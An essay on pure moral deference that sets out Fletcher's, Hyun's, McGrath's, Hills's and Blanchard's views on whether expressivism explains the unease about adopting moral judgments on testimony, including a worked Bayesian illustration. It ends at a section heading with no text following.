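# Expressivism and the Unease about Pure Moral Deference

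## What pure moral deference is, and what expressivism says about moral judgment

Pure moral deference is adopting a moral judgment solely because someone else holds it. Many people find this odd, although they routinely take facts about geography or tax on trust, and philosophers disagree about why it seems odd. Some try to explain the oddity through expressivism, the theory that a moral judgment is fundamentally an attitude for or against something rather than a belief about the facts. They argue that attitudes do not pass from one person to another as information does. Critics reply either that this argument leaves expressivists unable to account for the moral deference that everyone accepts, or that the oddity has nothing to do with the nature of moral judgment.

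Two cases from Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, illustrate the contrast. Someone on holiday has tickets to a boxing match and meets a friend on the way. He does not know where the stadium is, so when she says it is on 21st Street, he takes her word for it and sets off. Then she asks what he is going to see, hears that it is boxing, and says that watching boxing is morally wrong. He takes her word for that too and goes back to his hotel. The way he learned the address is unremarkable, but something seems amiss in how he came to think that watching boxing is wrong.

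Fletcher finds two claims in this reaction. The first is that pure moral deference seems problematic, and the unease is the psychological fact that it seems so to many people. The second, the asymmetry, is that pure moral deference seems more problematic than deference on most other subjects. Fletcher separates the two because the unease may come from something that moral deference shares with other kinds of deference, and a philosopher who looked only for what is peculiar to morality would then miss the source.

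### Pure and impure deference

People often rely on one another for moral opinions without troubling anyone, so a definition of pure moral deference has to exclude many ordinary cases. Hyun's (2017) dissertation *Essays on Moral Realism*, which defends the view that there are objective moral truths, sets three conditions. One person defers purely to another about a moral proposition if and only if (a) she judges the proposition true on the grounds that the other person does, (b) she does not take the other to be better informed about the relevant empirical facts, and (c) she has no reason to believe that she is suffering from some special cognitive impairment, such as drunkenness or lack of sleep. Moral deference that fails (b) or (c) is impure.

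In Hyun's Vegetarian Case, someone wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat and adopts another person's judgment. She does not think the other person knows more about factory farming, and she is neither drunk nor exhausted. She defers to avoid doing the moral reasoning herself, much as people leave their taxes to a specialist. The case meets all three conditions and is the sort that gives rise to the unease.

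Condition (b) fails in the Nazi Case, which Hyun takes from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. Someone who knows little history wants to know which Nazi officials committed the worst atrocities, and he accepts the verdict of a friend who has studied the record in depth and whose moral sensibilities are similar to his own. The verdict is a moral one, but the friend's advantage is historical information. Condition (c) fails in the Drunk Case. A man in a bar makes an insensitive joke that offends a friend, is too drunk to think clearly about whether he ought to apologize, and takes the designated driver's word that he should. McGrath suggests that he is in effect deferring to his own unimpaired self. Philosophers who report the unease say neither case troubles them much.

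In the Child Case, four-year-old Cynthia tries to steal her little sister's favorite toy. Her father tells her that stealing is wrong, and she believes it because he said so. Almost nobody objects to her deferring to him. Hyun treats this as a special kind of impaired deference because a young child's faculties are still developing.

The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate, Hills (2013) describes Karen Jones's character Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism but bad at recognizing any but egregious instances. He often cannot see why the women around him call a man sexist. Jones thinks he should have accepted their word, and Hills reports wide agreement that adults with good reason to distrust their own judgment may do so. It is unclear whether Peter is impaired in the sense of condition (c), since he is not drunk and may never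 outgrow his insensitivity. If he does count as impaired, it is hard to see why anyone with good reason to think another person the better moral judge would not, and the definition would then rule out sensible pure deference. It is better to read the condition narrowly, as covering temporary impairment and immaturity. On that reading, Peter's deference may well be pure, and many people accept it.

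McGrath pointed out to Pierson and Gibert, in the podcast interview *Are there moral experts?*, that deference on non-moral matters can be just as strange. If two people are looking out of the same window, it would be very odd for one to ask the other what the weather is like and defer to the answer. So the asymmetry between moral and non-moral deference should not rest on comparing a moral question, on which both people have the same information, with a factual question on which only one of them has any. McGrath's own pair of examples avoids this. A man in a car thinks he should turn right, but his wife, who has the better sense of direction, says left, so he turns left. The same man thinks that eating meat is fine, but his wife says that it is immoral, so he becomes a vegetarian and gives her say-so as his reason. In both cases the couple share the relevant information and he trusts her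 judgment over his own, but only the vegetarianism seems weird.

### Why a bare verdict is not enough

Many philosophers identify the troubling cases by what the speaker says. Testimony is pure in content if it states a moral verdict without giving grounds for it, as in "eating fish is wrong" rather than "eating fish is wrong because fish feel pain". Fletcher argues that purity in content is not enough to make a case troubling, since a hearer can use even a bare verdict in an ordinary, unproblematic way.

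In his example, a speaker and a hearer both accept that if fish feel pain when people catch or kill them, then eating them is wrong. The hearer knows that they both accept this, and that the speaker is an expert on which creatures feel pain. When she hears only the verdict that eating fish is wrong, she can treat it as evidence that fish feel pain, and conclude for herself that eating them is wrong because of the pain. The testimony was purely moral in content, but she drew a zoological claim from it. Fletcher calls this indirect reliance. A hearer also relies indirectly on a verdict when she uses it to corroborate a judgment she has already reached. Reliance is direct only when she forms the judgment solely on the basis of the testimony.

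Indirect reliance is probably very common. Adults have many beliefs about which non-moral facts would make an act wrong, and they tend to trust people who they think share those beliefs. Fletcher uses this to criticize a case from Philip Nickel, in which someone asks his mother whether to lend rent money to a friend who is addicted to heroin and alcohol. She says that he should offer the money once the friend gets his life together. Nickel meant the case to prompt the unease, but it is easy to feel none, because the son can readily take the answer as his mother's estimate of whether the loan would delay his friend's recovery. Reliance can be indirect in a similar way when speaker and hearer share a simple ethical theory. If both are clear-headed hedonistic utilitarians, who think that only pleasure and pain matter morally, "that is wrong" amounts to a report about net pleasure. Fletcher adds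 that when a religious authority calls an act wrong, a believer who already accepts that right and wrong depend on God's commands may be learning about those commands.

A test case, then, has to be both pure and direct, and Fletcher offers two. In one, a colleague who is asked about her weekend says "my cousin did something immoral" and stops there. The hearer knows nothing about the cousin and too little about the colleague's moral theory to guess what the cousin did, but judges that the cousin acted wrongly. In the other case, which comes from McGrath, the hearer has the same non-moral information about the death penalty as the speaker. He has considered the question carefully and either finds the practice permissible or remains undecided, but he judges it impermissible solely because the speaker says so. The cousin case is arguably weaker, since people let such remarks pass in conversation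 and may imagine some familiar misdeed without noticing. The death penalty case leaves less room for that, because the hearer has already thought about the question himself and defers anyway.

Fletcher also restricts the discussion to thin moral words, such as "wrong" and "good". A thick word like "cruel" seems to describe as well as evaluate, and philosophers dispute whether the description can be separated from the evaluation.

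### Seeming problematic and being problematic

The claim that pure moral deference seems problematic to many people is psychological. It does not entail the normative claim that something is wrong with pure moral deference. McGrath and Hyun try to explain why it seems problematic, and both allow that it may only seem so. Others start from the normative claim, including, on Hyun's reading, Paulina Sliwa and Allan Hazlett. An explanation can succeed for one claim and fail for the other, since an account of why people recoil from moral deference may not show that they have any reason to recoil.

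It is unclear how many people share the unease. Sreenivasen (2023) describes a consensus among philosophers writing on the subject that accepting moral advice carries "some kind of toxic stain", even when it is permissible on balance. They describe the stain with words such as "unacceptable" and "off-putting". But these philosophers are mostly reporting their own reactions. McGrath herself, as quoted by Hyun, speculated that the attitude may be common only in the "relatively secular, post-Enlightenment West" and more or less absent from many other cultures. Hyun adds that over five years of conversations he met many philosophers and non-philosophers who did not have it. This evidence is also anecdotal, but it is enough to rule out assuming that every competent moral thinker feels the unease.

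People who agree that something is wrong with pure moral deference disagree about what it is. The fault might lie in the judgment, in the person who forms it or in what she then does, and it might be moral or epistemic, that is, a fault in how she handles evidence and belief. Hills asks whether trusting pure moral testimony is unacceptable or merely less than ideal. Philosophers call those who find something wrong with forming moral judgments on testimony pessimists, and those who deny it optimists. Crisp (2014), in *Moral testimony pessimism*, defends pessimism as the view that such reliance is "morally or epistemically regrettable", meaning that there is a consideration against deferring, which other considerations may outweigh. Fileva, in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, also defends only a moderate pessimism. Sliwa, an optimist, thinks that one can fully explain why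 moral deference seems odd without conceding that there is anything wrong with taking a trustworthy person's word.

Robert Hopkins divides the pessimists into two camps. Unavailability pessimists hold that moral testimony does not make moral knowledge available to the hearer. Unusability pessimists grant that it can, but hold that some further norm makes it unacceptable to use that knowledge. Hopkins (2011), in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, develops the distinction for judgments of beauty, with the moral debate as a parallel, and argues that unusability is the more promising form. Suppose that, in the hearer's experience, an informant has nearly always been right about questions of a certain kind. The hearer can then infer by induction from that record that the informant's latest verdict is true. Unless induction never yields knowledge, the hearer can come to know this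 if the record is good enough and the verdict is true. A pessimist who thinks the hearer should still not adopt the verdict cannot object that the hearer lacks knowledge.

Hopkins argues that there can be a norm against believing what one is in a position to know, because experts live by such norms. A philosopher or chemist may regard a colleague as the better judge of a question at the core of their field, and accept that the colleague's word offers her knowledge, yet decline to adopt the conclusion until she has worked through the reasoning herself. The norm only requires her to hold back from believing, and never to believe something without regard to its truth. Hopkins rejects the description of the two camps as locating an epistemic problem and a moral one, because the further norm might itself concern how a person forms or justifies her beliefs. In the moral case, the norm that pessimists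 most often propose concerns moral understanding, which is the grasp of why something is right or wrong as opposed to the knowledge that it is.

### What state of mind a moral judgment is

This talk of moral knowledge assumes that people can have it, and what having it would involve depends on what a moral judgment is. The dispute therefore involves metaethics, the study of the nature of moral thought and language. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, presents the unease as a difficulty for those who believe in moral facts. The main metaethical theories differ over what state of mind a person expresses when she sincerely says, for instance, that eating meat is wrong.

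Cognitivists hold that a moral judgment is a belief that represents how things are. Someone who judges that eating meat is wrong represents it as having the property of wrongness, and her belief is true if and only if eating meat has that property. Moral realists are cognitivists who add that some moral beliefs are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Hyun illustrates this independence by comparing being funny with being square. Whether something is funny depends partly on how people are disposed to react to it, while whether it is square does not, and realists think wrongness is like squareness in this respect. Philosophers also use "realism" more loosely, and *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay 2007) distinguishes semantic, ontological, metaphysical and normative senses of it. The argument about deference mostly concerns realism as Hyun defines it.

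Not every cognitivist is a realist. Error theorists agree that "eating meat is wrong" expresses a belief about a moral fact, but hold that all such beliefs are untrue because there are no moral facts. Simple subjectivists hold that the sentence expresses the speaker's belief that she disapproves of eating meat. The standard objection is that simple subjectivism rules out moral disagreement. If one person means only that she disapproves of eating meat, and another means only that he does not, then both can be right, so they have not contradicted each other.

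Noncognitivists deny that moral judgments are representational beliefs. A belief is supposed to fit the world and is at fault if it does not, whereas a person with a desire wants the world to change. Noncognitivists class moral judgments as conative attitudes, which move a person toward or against something and include desires, sentiments, plans and the acceptance of norms. The view is attractive partly because sincere moral judgments seem to come with motivation. If someone says that eating meat is wrong but has no inclination to avoid it or to object when others eat it, people suspect that she does not mean what she says.

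The best-known early version is A. J. Ayer's emotivism, set out in *Language, Truth, and Logic* (1936). Ayer, a logical positivist, held that a sentence expresses a proposition, something true or false, only if it is true or false by definition or if experience could in principle verify it. Claims about irreducible moral properties meet neither condition, so he concluded that moral sentences express feelings. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* recounts, he compared the claim that lying is wrong to the exclamation "Lying!!", where the exclamation marks convey a special sort of moral disapproval. On this view, "Eating meat is wrong" is something like "Eating meat!!", which is neither true nor false. The speaker expresses her disapproval, whereas subjectivists think she reports it.

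Emotivism had trouble explaining moral sentences that don't express the speaker's feelings. Someone undecided about meat can say "If eating meat is wrong, then serving it to guests is wrong" without expressing disapproval of eating it. Yet anyone who accepts both that conditional and that eating meat is wrong can validly infer that serving it to guests is wrong, and the inference is valid only if "eating meat is wrong" means the same thing in both premises. This is the Frege-Geach problem, named after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. It forced noncognitivists to give a positive account of what moral sentences mean, after they had mostly focused on what such sentences don't mean.

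Expressivists hold that the meaning of a moral sentence is given by the conative attitude it expresses. Many of them extend the approach to all sentences, so that "it is snowing" gets its meaning from the belief that it is snowing. For conditionals such as "if eating meat is wrong, then serving it is wrong", Simon Blackburn proposed in 1984 a higher-order attitude, roughly a commitment to disapproving of serving meat upon disapproving of eating it. If someone has that commitment and disapproves of eating meat but does not mind serving it, her attitudes clash, and for Blackburn this clash takes the place of logical contradiction. Philosophers still dispute whether any such logic of attitudes can work. Mark Schroeder has complained that expressivists have made very little progress with verbs such as "wonders whether". This matters for deference because the person in the Vegetarian Case begins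 by wondering whether eating meat is permissible, and an expressivist has to explain what she is doing.

Expressivists also disagree about which attitude a moral judgment consists in. Allan Gibbard argued in 1990 that moral judgments are acceptances of norms, so "eating meat is wrong" would express the speaker's acceptance of norms that forbid eating meat. By 2003 he held that they are acceptances of plans, so the same sentence would express something like a plan that rules out eating it. Neither state is a feeling, since a person can decide never to eat meat without being angry at those who do. As Hyun points out, this means Gibbard cannot use Fletcher's explanation of the unease, which depends on how hard it is to acquire sentiments from someone else's testimony.

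For Blackburn, much as for Ayer, the sentence expresses disapproval, but Blackburn thinks he can also speak of moral truth, knowledge and error. His program, quasi-realism, tries to earn the right to do so without the realist's metaphysics. Its main tool is minimalism about truth, the view that to judge a claim true is simply to make the claim. The words "it is true that" do not ascribe a further property to the claim, such as correspondence with reality. Blackburn judges that stealing is wrong, so he is also willing to say that it is true that stealing is wrong, and in saying so he expresses the same disapproval again. He can treat related notions the same way. A proposition becomes whatever a sentence that can be true expresses, and to believe a proposition is just to accept such a sentence. He can then say that there are moral beliefs, and perhaps moral knowledge, without further assumptions.

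Minimalism is controversial, since many philosophers think that truth is a real property of the things that have it. Another worry is that if the expressivist can say that the wrongness of eating meat is a truth which some people know and others fail to see, he and the realist have nothing left to disagree about. The usual reply is that they differ over what accepting a moral sentence consists in. For the expressivist, it still consists in having a conative attitude, whatever he is then entitled to call it. Whether or not this reply succeeds, a quasi-realist cannot explain the unease, as Ayer might have, by saying that there is no moral truth for one person to learn from another.

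Hybrid theorists hold that a moral judgment combines a belief with a conative attitude. Pejoratives are a familiar model. A Southerner who remarks that Molly is dating a yankee expresses both a belief that the man is from the North and a low opinion of him. On the first version of Michael Ridge's ecumenical expressivism, "eating meat is wrong" expresses disapproval of things that have a certain property, together with the belief that eating meat has that property. The property varies from speaker to speaker. A utilitarian may disapprove of whatever fails to maximize utility, a Kantian of whatever disrespects people's autonomy. A hearer might then take the belief on trust without coming to disapprove of anything. And if a utilitarian tells a Kantian that eating meat is wrong, he expresses a belief about utility, but she would need a belief about autonomy to share his verdict.

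## The argument that the unease favors noncognitivism over realism

If there are moral facts to discover, some people have presumably discovered more than others. We would expect everyone else to learn from these people, as they learn chemistry from chemists, and to see nothing odd in it. McGrath raised this difficulty for moral realists in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) and developed it in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If noncognitivists can explain the unease and realists cannot, then the unease is evidence for noncognitivism.

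### McGrath's puzzle

McGrath begins with subjects on which nobody minds deference, such as taxes, the weather and physics. As Hyun presents her reasoning, deferring about these subjects is appropriate because some people judge them more reliably than others. Meteorologists predict the weather better than other people, so it makes sense to take their word for it.

If realists are right, morality should be similar. In a passage that Fletcher quotes, McGrath describes the realist's moral facts as "neither trivial nor completely unknowable". The puzzle depends on both conditions, because a person has reason to defer only if she doesn't already know the answer and someone else might. Realists also deny that each person is automatically the best judge of whether her own moral claims are true. So some people should judge moral questions more reliably than others, and deferring to them should seem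 as ordinary as deferring to a meteorologist.

*Moral realism and reliance on moral testimony* (Blanchard 2018) illustrates the contrast with two cases. Eleazar, an Orthodox Jew, wants to know whether two foods have the same status under Jewish dietary law. He could work it out with some study, but he asks his friend Esther, whom he considers reliable on the subject, and believes her answer. Nothing seems wrong with this. But it is disconcerting if he wonders whether men and women have equal moral status and comes to believe that they do because Esther, whom he also considers reliable about morality, says so.

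The pair is not ideal, as Blanchard acknowledges. It is obvious that men and women have equal moral status, and it may be inappropriate to defer about anything obvious. The more common example, eating meat, is also flawed because experts disagree about it, and perhaps nobody should simply defer on any question, moral or not, that divides experts. The puzzle arises only if deference is odder because the question is moral.

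A realist might respond by denying that there are moral experts. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, consider one way of doing this, on which "permissible" is a vague word and abortion is a borderline case of it. Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If they are right, there would be a fact about whether abortion is permissible, but nobody would be better placed than anyone else to know it. Davia and Palmira reply that not every moral question is borderline, since torturing babies for fun is clearly impermissible.

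That reply is incomplete, because nearly everyone knows that such torture is wrong and so doesn't need an expert to tell them. Slavery is a better example, because many people once defended it and it is now clearly wrong. A realist will want to say that its opponents recognized a moral fact that its defenders missed. Anyone who believes in this sort of moral progress can hardly deny that some people have been better judges of moral questions than others.

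McGrath does not conclude that realism is false. In the abstract of *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, she endorses one response as the most promising of those she surveys, and says that her main aim is to show how formidable the puzzle is. Later, in a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2023) proposes that any source of ordinary empirical knowledge is also a potential source of moral knowledge. Testimony is one such source, so if she is right, people can in principle learn moral truths from one another.

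### Two ways to use the unease against realists

Hyun, who is a realist, reconstructs the argument against his own view in five steps:

1. Pure moral deference seems problematic to many people.
2. Some antirealist theories provide a good explanation of this.
3. Moral realism does not.
4. If one of two competing theories of a subject explains a significant fact about it well and the other does not, that fact counts significantly in favor of the theory that explains it.
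5. So the unease counts significantly in favor of some antirealist theories over moral realism.

Hyun calls this the Rebutting Puzzle and regards the second and third steps as the contentious ones. Its conclusion is fairly modest, since a realist could accept it and still think that other evidence favors realism more strongly. Davia and Palmira state the puzzle as a more ambitious argument. If realism is true, there are moral experts. If there are moral experts, deference to them should not be suspicious. But moral deference does seem suspicious, so realism is false. This conclusion does not follow, since deference may seem suspicious without being so. Hyun's version avoids this problem by treating the fact that deference seems suspicious as something a theory should explain.

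Hyun also describes an Undercutting Puzzle, which he thinks philosophers have overlooked. It concerns the realist David Brink's argument that realism best explains how people think and argue about morality. People make moral claims as assertions, many of which refer to moral properties. They also behave as if there were moral facts: they argue as if moral questions had right answers, deliberate when they are unsure, and think they might be mistaken. Brink takes this to create a presumption in favor of realism. But people are also reluctant to hand their moral thinking over to someone else, and this reluctance is part of moral practice too. If realists cannot explain it, realism fits that practice less well than Brink supposes.

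The Undercutting Puzzle would weaken Brink's argument even if every antirealist explanation failed, but it is unclear by how much. The unease may be confined to some people in some cultures, whereas arguing about moral questions is presumably far more widespread. Hyun allows that the unease alone might do little damage to Brink's argument, and suggests that antirealists could add other facts that realists may struggle to explain. One is that people strongly resist using moral beliefs as evidence against scientific theses, and another is that many people are inclined to say that in ethics "it's all relative".

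### Hills's challenge to cognitivism

McGrath's puzzle concerns moral facts and the people who know them. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, raises a parallel problem about the nature of moral judgment. She argues that beliefs characteristically respond to testimony, and should do so when the believer regards the testimony as good evidence. The believer need not accept all testimony, but she weighs it with the rest of her evidence. But plausibly, moral judgments should not respond to pure moral testimony. If so, they seem to lack a characteristic feature of beliefs, which is awkward for cognitivists, who say that moral judgments are beliefs.

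Hills needs a stronger premise than McGrath, who needs only the psychological fact that pure moral deference seems odd. Hills's problem arises only if moral judgments really should not respond to pure testimony, and optimists about moral testimony deny that. Pessimists can also resist the conclusion. Hopkins's chemist will not simply take a colleague's word on a core question in her field, but the judgment she withholds would be an ordinary belief about chemistry. So a norm against relying on testimony for a judgment does not show that the judgment would not be a belief.

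Hills's own solution is to distinguish belief in a broad sense from belief in a narrow sense. She describes a state, the moral "ulief", that is a belief only in the broad sense. If moral judgments are like this, a cognitivist can still call them beliefs without expecting them to behave like beliefs about the weather. Blanchard observes that McGrath and Hills both go on to defend the theories they challenge. So does Julia Driver, who asks why moral deference seems less appropriate than deference about art if moral norms are objective.

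### No truth to acquire and no knowledge to pass on

The simplest noncognitivist explanation of the unease is that pure moral deference is pointless. People ask a meteorologist about tomorrow's weather because they want a judgment that is likely to be true. But if Ayer was right that moral judgments are neither true nor false, someone who takes her friend's word that eating meat is wrong cannot acquire a true judgment by doing so. Hyun calls this the No-Truth Account and suggests that McGrath and Paulina Sliwa may have something like it in mind when they say that simple noncognitivism easily explains the unease. In his version, people feel uneasy because they recognize, perhaps only implicitly, that the deference is pointless.

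A related explanation appeals to knowledge. People defer to others partly because others know things that they do not. In her survey, Hills lists two ways this could fail for morality. There may be no moral knowledge, or there may be some that testimony cannot transmit. Both are forms of what Hopkins calls unavailability pessimism. A simple noncognitivist has a straightforward reason to deny that there is moral knowledge. Philosophers usually hold that knowledge requires true belief, and on the simple noncognitivist's view a moral judgment is not a belief and cannot be true. So the friend who says that eating meat is wrong has no moral knowledge to pass on.

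Error theorists can say this too, since they think that all moral beliefs are untrue and so deny that anyone has moral knowledge. A skeptic could even combine the explanation with moral realism, by holding that there are moral facts but nobody knows them. Fletcher notes that one can read Bernard Williams as reasoning in the other direction. On this reading, if there were ethical knowledge, there would be ethical experts to whom people could simply defer. Williams found such experts impossible, which would give him a reason to doubt that there is ethical knowledge.

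Many philosophers now think that testimony can transmit moral knowledge. Blanchard quotes Driver's report of a consensus that a person can know an act is wrong solely on the word of a reliable and trustworthy authority. Hopkins's argument from an informant's track record supports the same conclusion. That argument assumes that moral verdicts are sometimes true, so an emotivist can resist it by denying moral truth. But her explanation from knowledge then depends on that denial, which makes it no more secure than the No-Truth Account.

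### Children, drunks and borrowed information

Hyun mainly objects that the No-Truth Account implies too much. If moral judgments are never true, then four-year-old Cynthia does not acquire a true judgment by deferring to her father, and neither does the drunk man who defers to the designated driver or the man who asks his better-informed friend about Nazi officials. Their deference should be just as pointless as that of the person who defers about eating meat. If people are uneasy about her because they sense that her deference is pointless, they should be uneasy about the others too, but they are not, or are at least much less so. Hyun credits Hills with an earlier version of this criticism, about young children.

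The emotivist can defend herself in two of these cases. When the friend says that an official was among the worst, the hearer can infer something about what that official did, and historical claims can be true. Since the friends have similar moral sensibilities, the hearer can also expect to feel as his friend does once he knows the details. The driver's verdict also gives the drunk man evidence of how he will feel about his joke when he is sober, and a prediction about his own feelings can be true or false. The emotivist can therefore say that both men have a reason to defer, although neither acquires a moral truth.

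Cynthia's case is harder for the emotivist, because she does not use her father's verdict to find out about any non-moral fact and is hardly trying to predict what she will feel as an adult. The emotivist might say that her father is trying to give her an attitude against stealing and that it doesn't matter whether the attitude is true. This plausibly describes part of what parents do. But an emotivist who says this concedes that moral deference can have a purpose other than acquiring a true judgment. An adult's deference might then have such a purpose too, so the emotivist needs some other reason to object to it.

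Moral reflection raises a similar problem. Suppose the person who wonders about eating meat thinks about it for a week and decides that it is wrong. If no moral judgment is true, reflection has not given her a true judgment either. Yet people who are uneasy about deference usually think she should have reflected. An emotivist can say that reflection helps a person settle what she feels, whether or not there is any truth to find. But the emotivist then has to explain why reflection is a better way to settle one's feelings than trusting a friend, and the absence of moral truth does not explain that.

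Contemporary expressivists face a more basic difficulty. Those who follow Blackburn in accepting moral truths can't call moral deference pointless on the grounds that there are none. They may even face McGrath's puzzle themselves. David Enoch, whom Blanchard cites, argues that a similar puzzle arises for any theory on which some moral judgments are "in some way more okay than others". Blackburn wants to say that the defenders of slavery were mistaken and their opponents were not. If some people's moral judgments are better than others', it is natural to ask why those with worse judgment should not defer to those with better. According to Hyun, Sliwa concludes that the most plausible versions of noncognitivism have no advantage over realism here. Fletcher's suggestion that people cannot easily acquire sentiments on someone else's word does not depend on denying moral truth, so some quasi-realists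 can use it.

### Subjectivist and constructivist explanations

Simple subjectivists, who are cognitivists, explain the unease differently. On their view, someone who says that eating meat is wrong is reporting her own disapproval, and each person is normally the best judge of what she disapproves of. McGrath infers that moral deference would be odd for the same reason it is odd to ask someone else about one's own mental states. Hyun replies that children and drunk people are often the best judges of what they disapprove of, so their deference should also seem odd. He adds a case in which someone hears Jake say that eating meat is wrong, asks Jill whether what Jake said was true, and accepts her answer. On the subjectivist view, the question is about Jake's state of mind, which Jill may well know. Hyun assumes that people would still be uneasy, and if he is right, subjectivists have not explained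 why.

Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on the outcome of some procedure of deliberation. McGrath suggests that, if they are right, a person who defers mistakenly treats morality as a "repository of antecedently existing facts" instead of something that deliberation settles. But deference probably doesn't involve this mistake. A person who accepts a theorem on a mathematician's word need not assume that numbers exist independently of human minds. Hyun grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but objects that people happily defer about etiquette and fashion, which nobody thinks are independent of human minds.

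Davia and Palmira argue that some constructivists face the puzzle as much as realists do. Christine Korsgaard holds that anyone who acts at all is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the demand to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. An act that violates it is then wrong whoever is judging. Since some people might be better than others at working out what the imperative requires, Korsgaard has as much reason as a realist to expect moral experts. McGrath thinks the puzzle does not threaten Korsgaard's theory, but Davia and Palmira disagree. They think relativist constructivists, for whom moral truths vary with each person's practical commitments, can explain the unease more easily. In their view, the claim that moral questions have the same answers whoever asks them is what makes the unease puzzling. Many philosophers who are not realists accept that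 claim.

### What realists should expect

The third step of Hyun's reconstruction depends on whether realists should expect people to be comfortable with moral deference. Blanchard thinks McGrath's argument confuses two senses in which deference might be appropriate. It is epistemically appropriate if it is a good way to acquire true beliefs or knowledge, and morally appropriate if there is nothing morally wrong with it. A method can be epistemically appropriate but morally wrong, as when someone is placed under constant surveillance, which is an excellent way to find out what she does but normally a wrongful invasion of her privacy. Realism is a theory of what moral facts are and how people can know them, so it implies at most that moral deference is epistemically appropriate. If people are troubled by a moral fault in the person who defers, a realist can agree with them.

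Blanchard offers three reasons for thinking that the fault is moral rather than epistemic. First, a reliable person's word is good evidence for someone who simply wants to know moral truths, and only a person who already rejects realism has grounds to say that moral content stops testimony from passing on truth or justification. Second, when someone has a justified true belief but is right only by luck (a Gettier case), people readily say that she lacks knowledge, whereas in cases of moral deference they are more likely to think that something is questionable about the person or what she is doing. Third, the most popular accounts of what is wrong with deference concern moral shortcomings, such as lacking the understanding that a good person would have. But Blanchard's description of the reaction is another philosopher's report of intuitions, and some people may be uneasy without any clear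 idea of whether the fault is moral or epistemic.

Blanchard concludes that if the fault is a moral one, it cannot count against realism even in principle. This is not enough to answer Hyun's version of the argument, because evidence can favor one theory over another even if the second makes no prediction about it. If noncognitivists had a reason to expect the unease and realists had no reason to expect either unease or comfort, the unease would still favor noncognitivism to some degree. Blanchard's better reply is that noncognitivism may make no prediction either. Like realism, it is a theory about the nature of moral judgments, and it does not by itself imply that people who defer have a moral fault. If neither theory gives any reason to expect the unease, the unease is not evidence for either.

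### How much the unease could support noncognitivism

Some invented numbers show how much depends on these disagreements. Suppose, for simplicity, that noncognitivism and realism are the only two options, which in fact they are not. Before considering the unease, someone thinks that noncognitivism has a probability of 0.3, perhaps because she is worried about the Frege-Geach problem. That leaves 0.7 for realism. She thinks that many people would be uneasy about pure moral deference with a probability of 0.8 if noncognitivism is true and 0.4 if realism is true. By Bayes's theorem, she should now give noncognitivism a probability of

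(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46.

So if noncognitivists can explain the unease much better than realists can, the unease strengthens their case considerably, though on these numbers realism is still slightly more probable. Now suppose realists have a good explanation too, perhaps because people care about thinking moral questions through for themselves whether or not there are moral facts. She raises the probability of the unease given realism from 0.4 to 0.7. The probability of noncognitivism is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.49), or about 0.33, barely above the 0.3 she started with.

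She should also account for the fact that people are not uneasy about children and drunks. Suppose she again gives the unease about pure deference a probability of 0.8 if noncognitivism is true and 0.4 if realism is true. Given this unease, she thinks the probability that people would be comfortable with the other cases is only 0.3 if noncognitivism is true, because she is relying on the No-Truth Account, but 0.8 if realism is true. The probability of both reactions is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 on noncognitivism and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 on realism. Her probability for noncognitivism falls to about 0.24, below where it started. If she accepts the emotivist's replies about the drunk man and the Nazi officials, she should use a figure higher than 0.3, and the drop will be smaller or disappear.

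These calculations treat noncognitivism as a single theory, but many of its contemporary defenders cannot use the No-Truth Account. Suppose that the initial 0.3 consists of 0.1 for emotivism and 0.2 for quasi-realism. Emotivists can explain the unease, so its probability given emotivism is 0.8. Quasi-realists explain it no better than realists do, so its probability given quasi-realism is 0.4. Updating on the unease alone raises emotivism from 0.1 to about 0.18 and lowers quasi-realism from 0.2 to about 0.18. The unease can support quasi-realism only if quasi-realists can explain it without relying on the absence of moral truth.

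## Whether an attitude can be taken on someone else's say-so

Expressivists who accept moral truths can still explain the unease if conative attitudes are hard to acquire from other people. Fletcher works out this explanation in detail. Suppose a moral judgment is a sentiment such as anger or blame, and people can rarely form such a sentiment on someone's word alone. Then anyone who claims to have adopted a moral judgment this way claims to have done something people can rarely do.

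The idea that an attitude is hard to take on someone else's say-so fits how people react to reports of moral deference. If someone asks where the stadium is, "It's on 21st Street. Ruth told me" is a good answer. But if someone asks whether it is wrong to watch boxing, "It's wrong. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke, or like a roundabout way of reporting Ruth's opinion. The reply might sound odd only because people expect a reason along with a moral verdict, so Fletcher suggests having the listener ask "How do you know?" before the speaker mentions Ruth. "Ruth told me" still sounds odd. If the speaker insists that he holds the view, and only because of Ruth, people are likely to suspect that he holds it half-heartedly and will soon drop it.

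Fletcher compares moral deference with wishful thinking. Wishful thinking is bad partly because people act on the beliefs it produces, but it would be strange even in someone who never acted on them, because it is strange to be able to produce beliefs that way. He thinks moral deference is similarly strange, whatever the person goes on to do.

### Impossible or only difficult

Fletcher's thesis is that it is impossible (in the strong version) or at least difficult (in the weak version) to form desire-like moral sentiments, such as anger, blame, guilt and resentment, on the basis of pure and direct testimony.

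If expressivists are right that moral judgments are such sentiments, the strong form implies that nobody ever defers purely and directly about morality. The man who goes back to his hotel would not have judged that watching boxing is wrong. At most, he would believe that his friend thinks so, or have decided to act as if it were wrong. Hopkins's unavailability pessimists say that moral testimony cannot give the hearer knowledge, but this view goes further and implies that it cannot give him the judgment either.

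The weak form implies only that the man has done something surprising. It is the safer claim, and Fletcher relies on it. He points out that if pure moral deference were impossible, there would be only apparent instances of it, so an expressivist would not strictly be explaining why it is problematic.

Fletcher also clarifies in a note that he denies only that people can rationally form an attitude solely on the basis of being told that it is desirable. He does not deny that being told this sometimes causes them to have it. His claim also differs from the claim that forming the attitude is difficult. Wishful thinking, for example, is irrational, but many people find it easy. Some objections to Fletcher threaten only one of these two claims.

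### Useful attitudes and fitting attitudes

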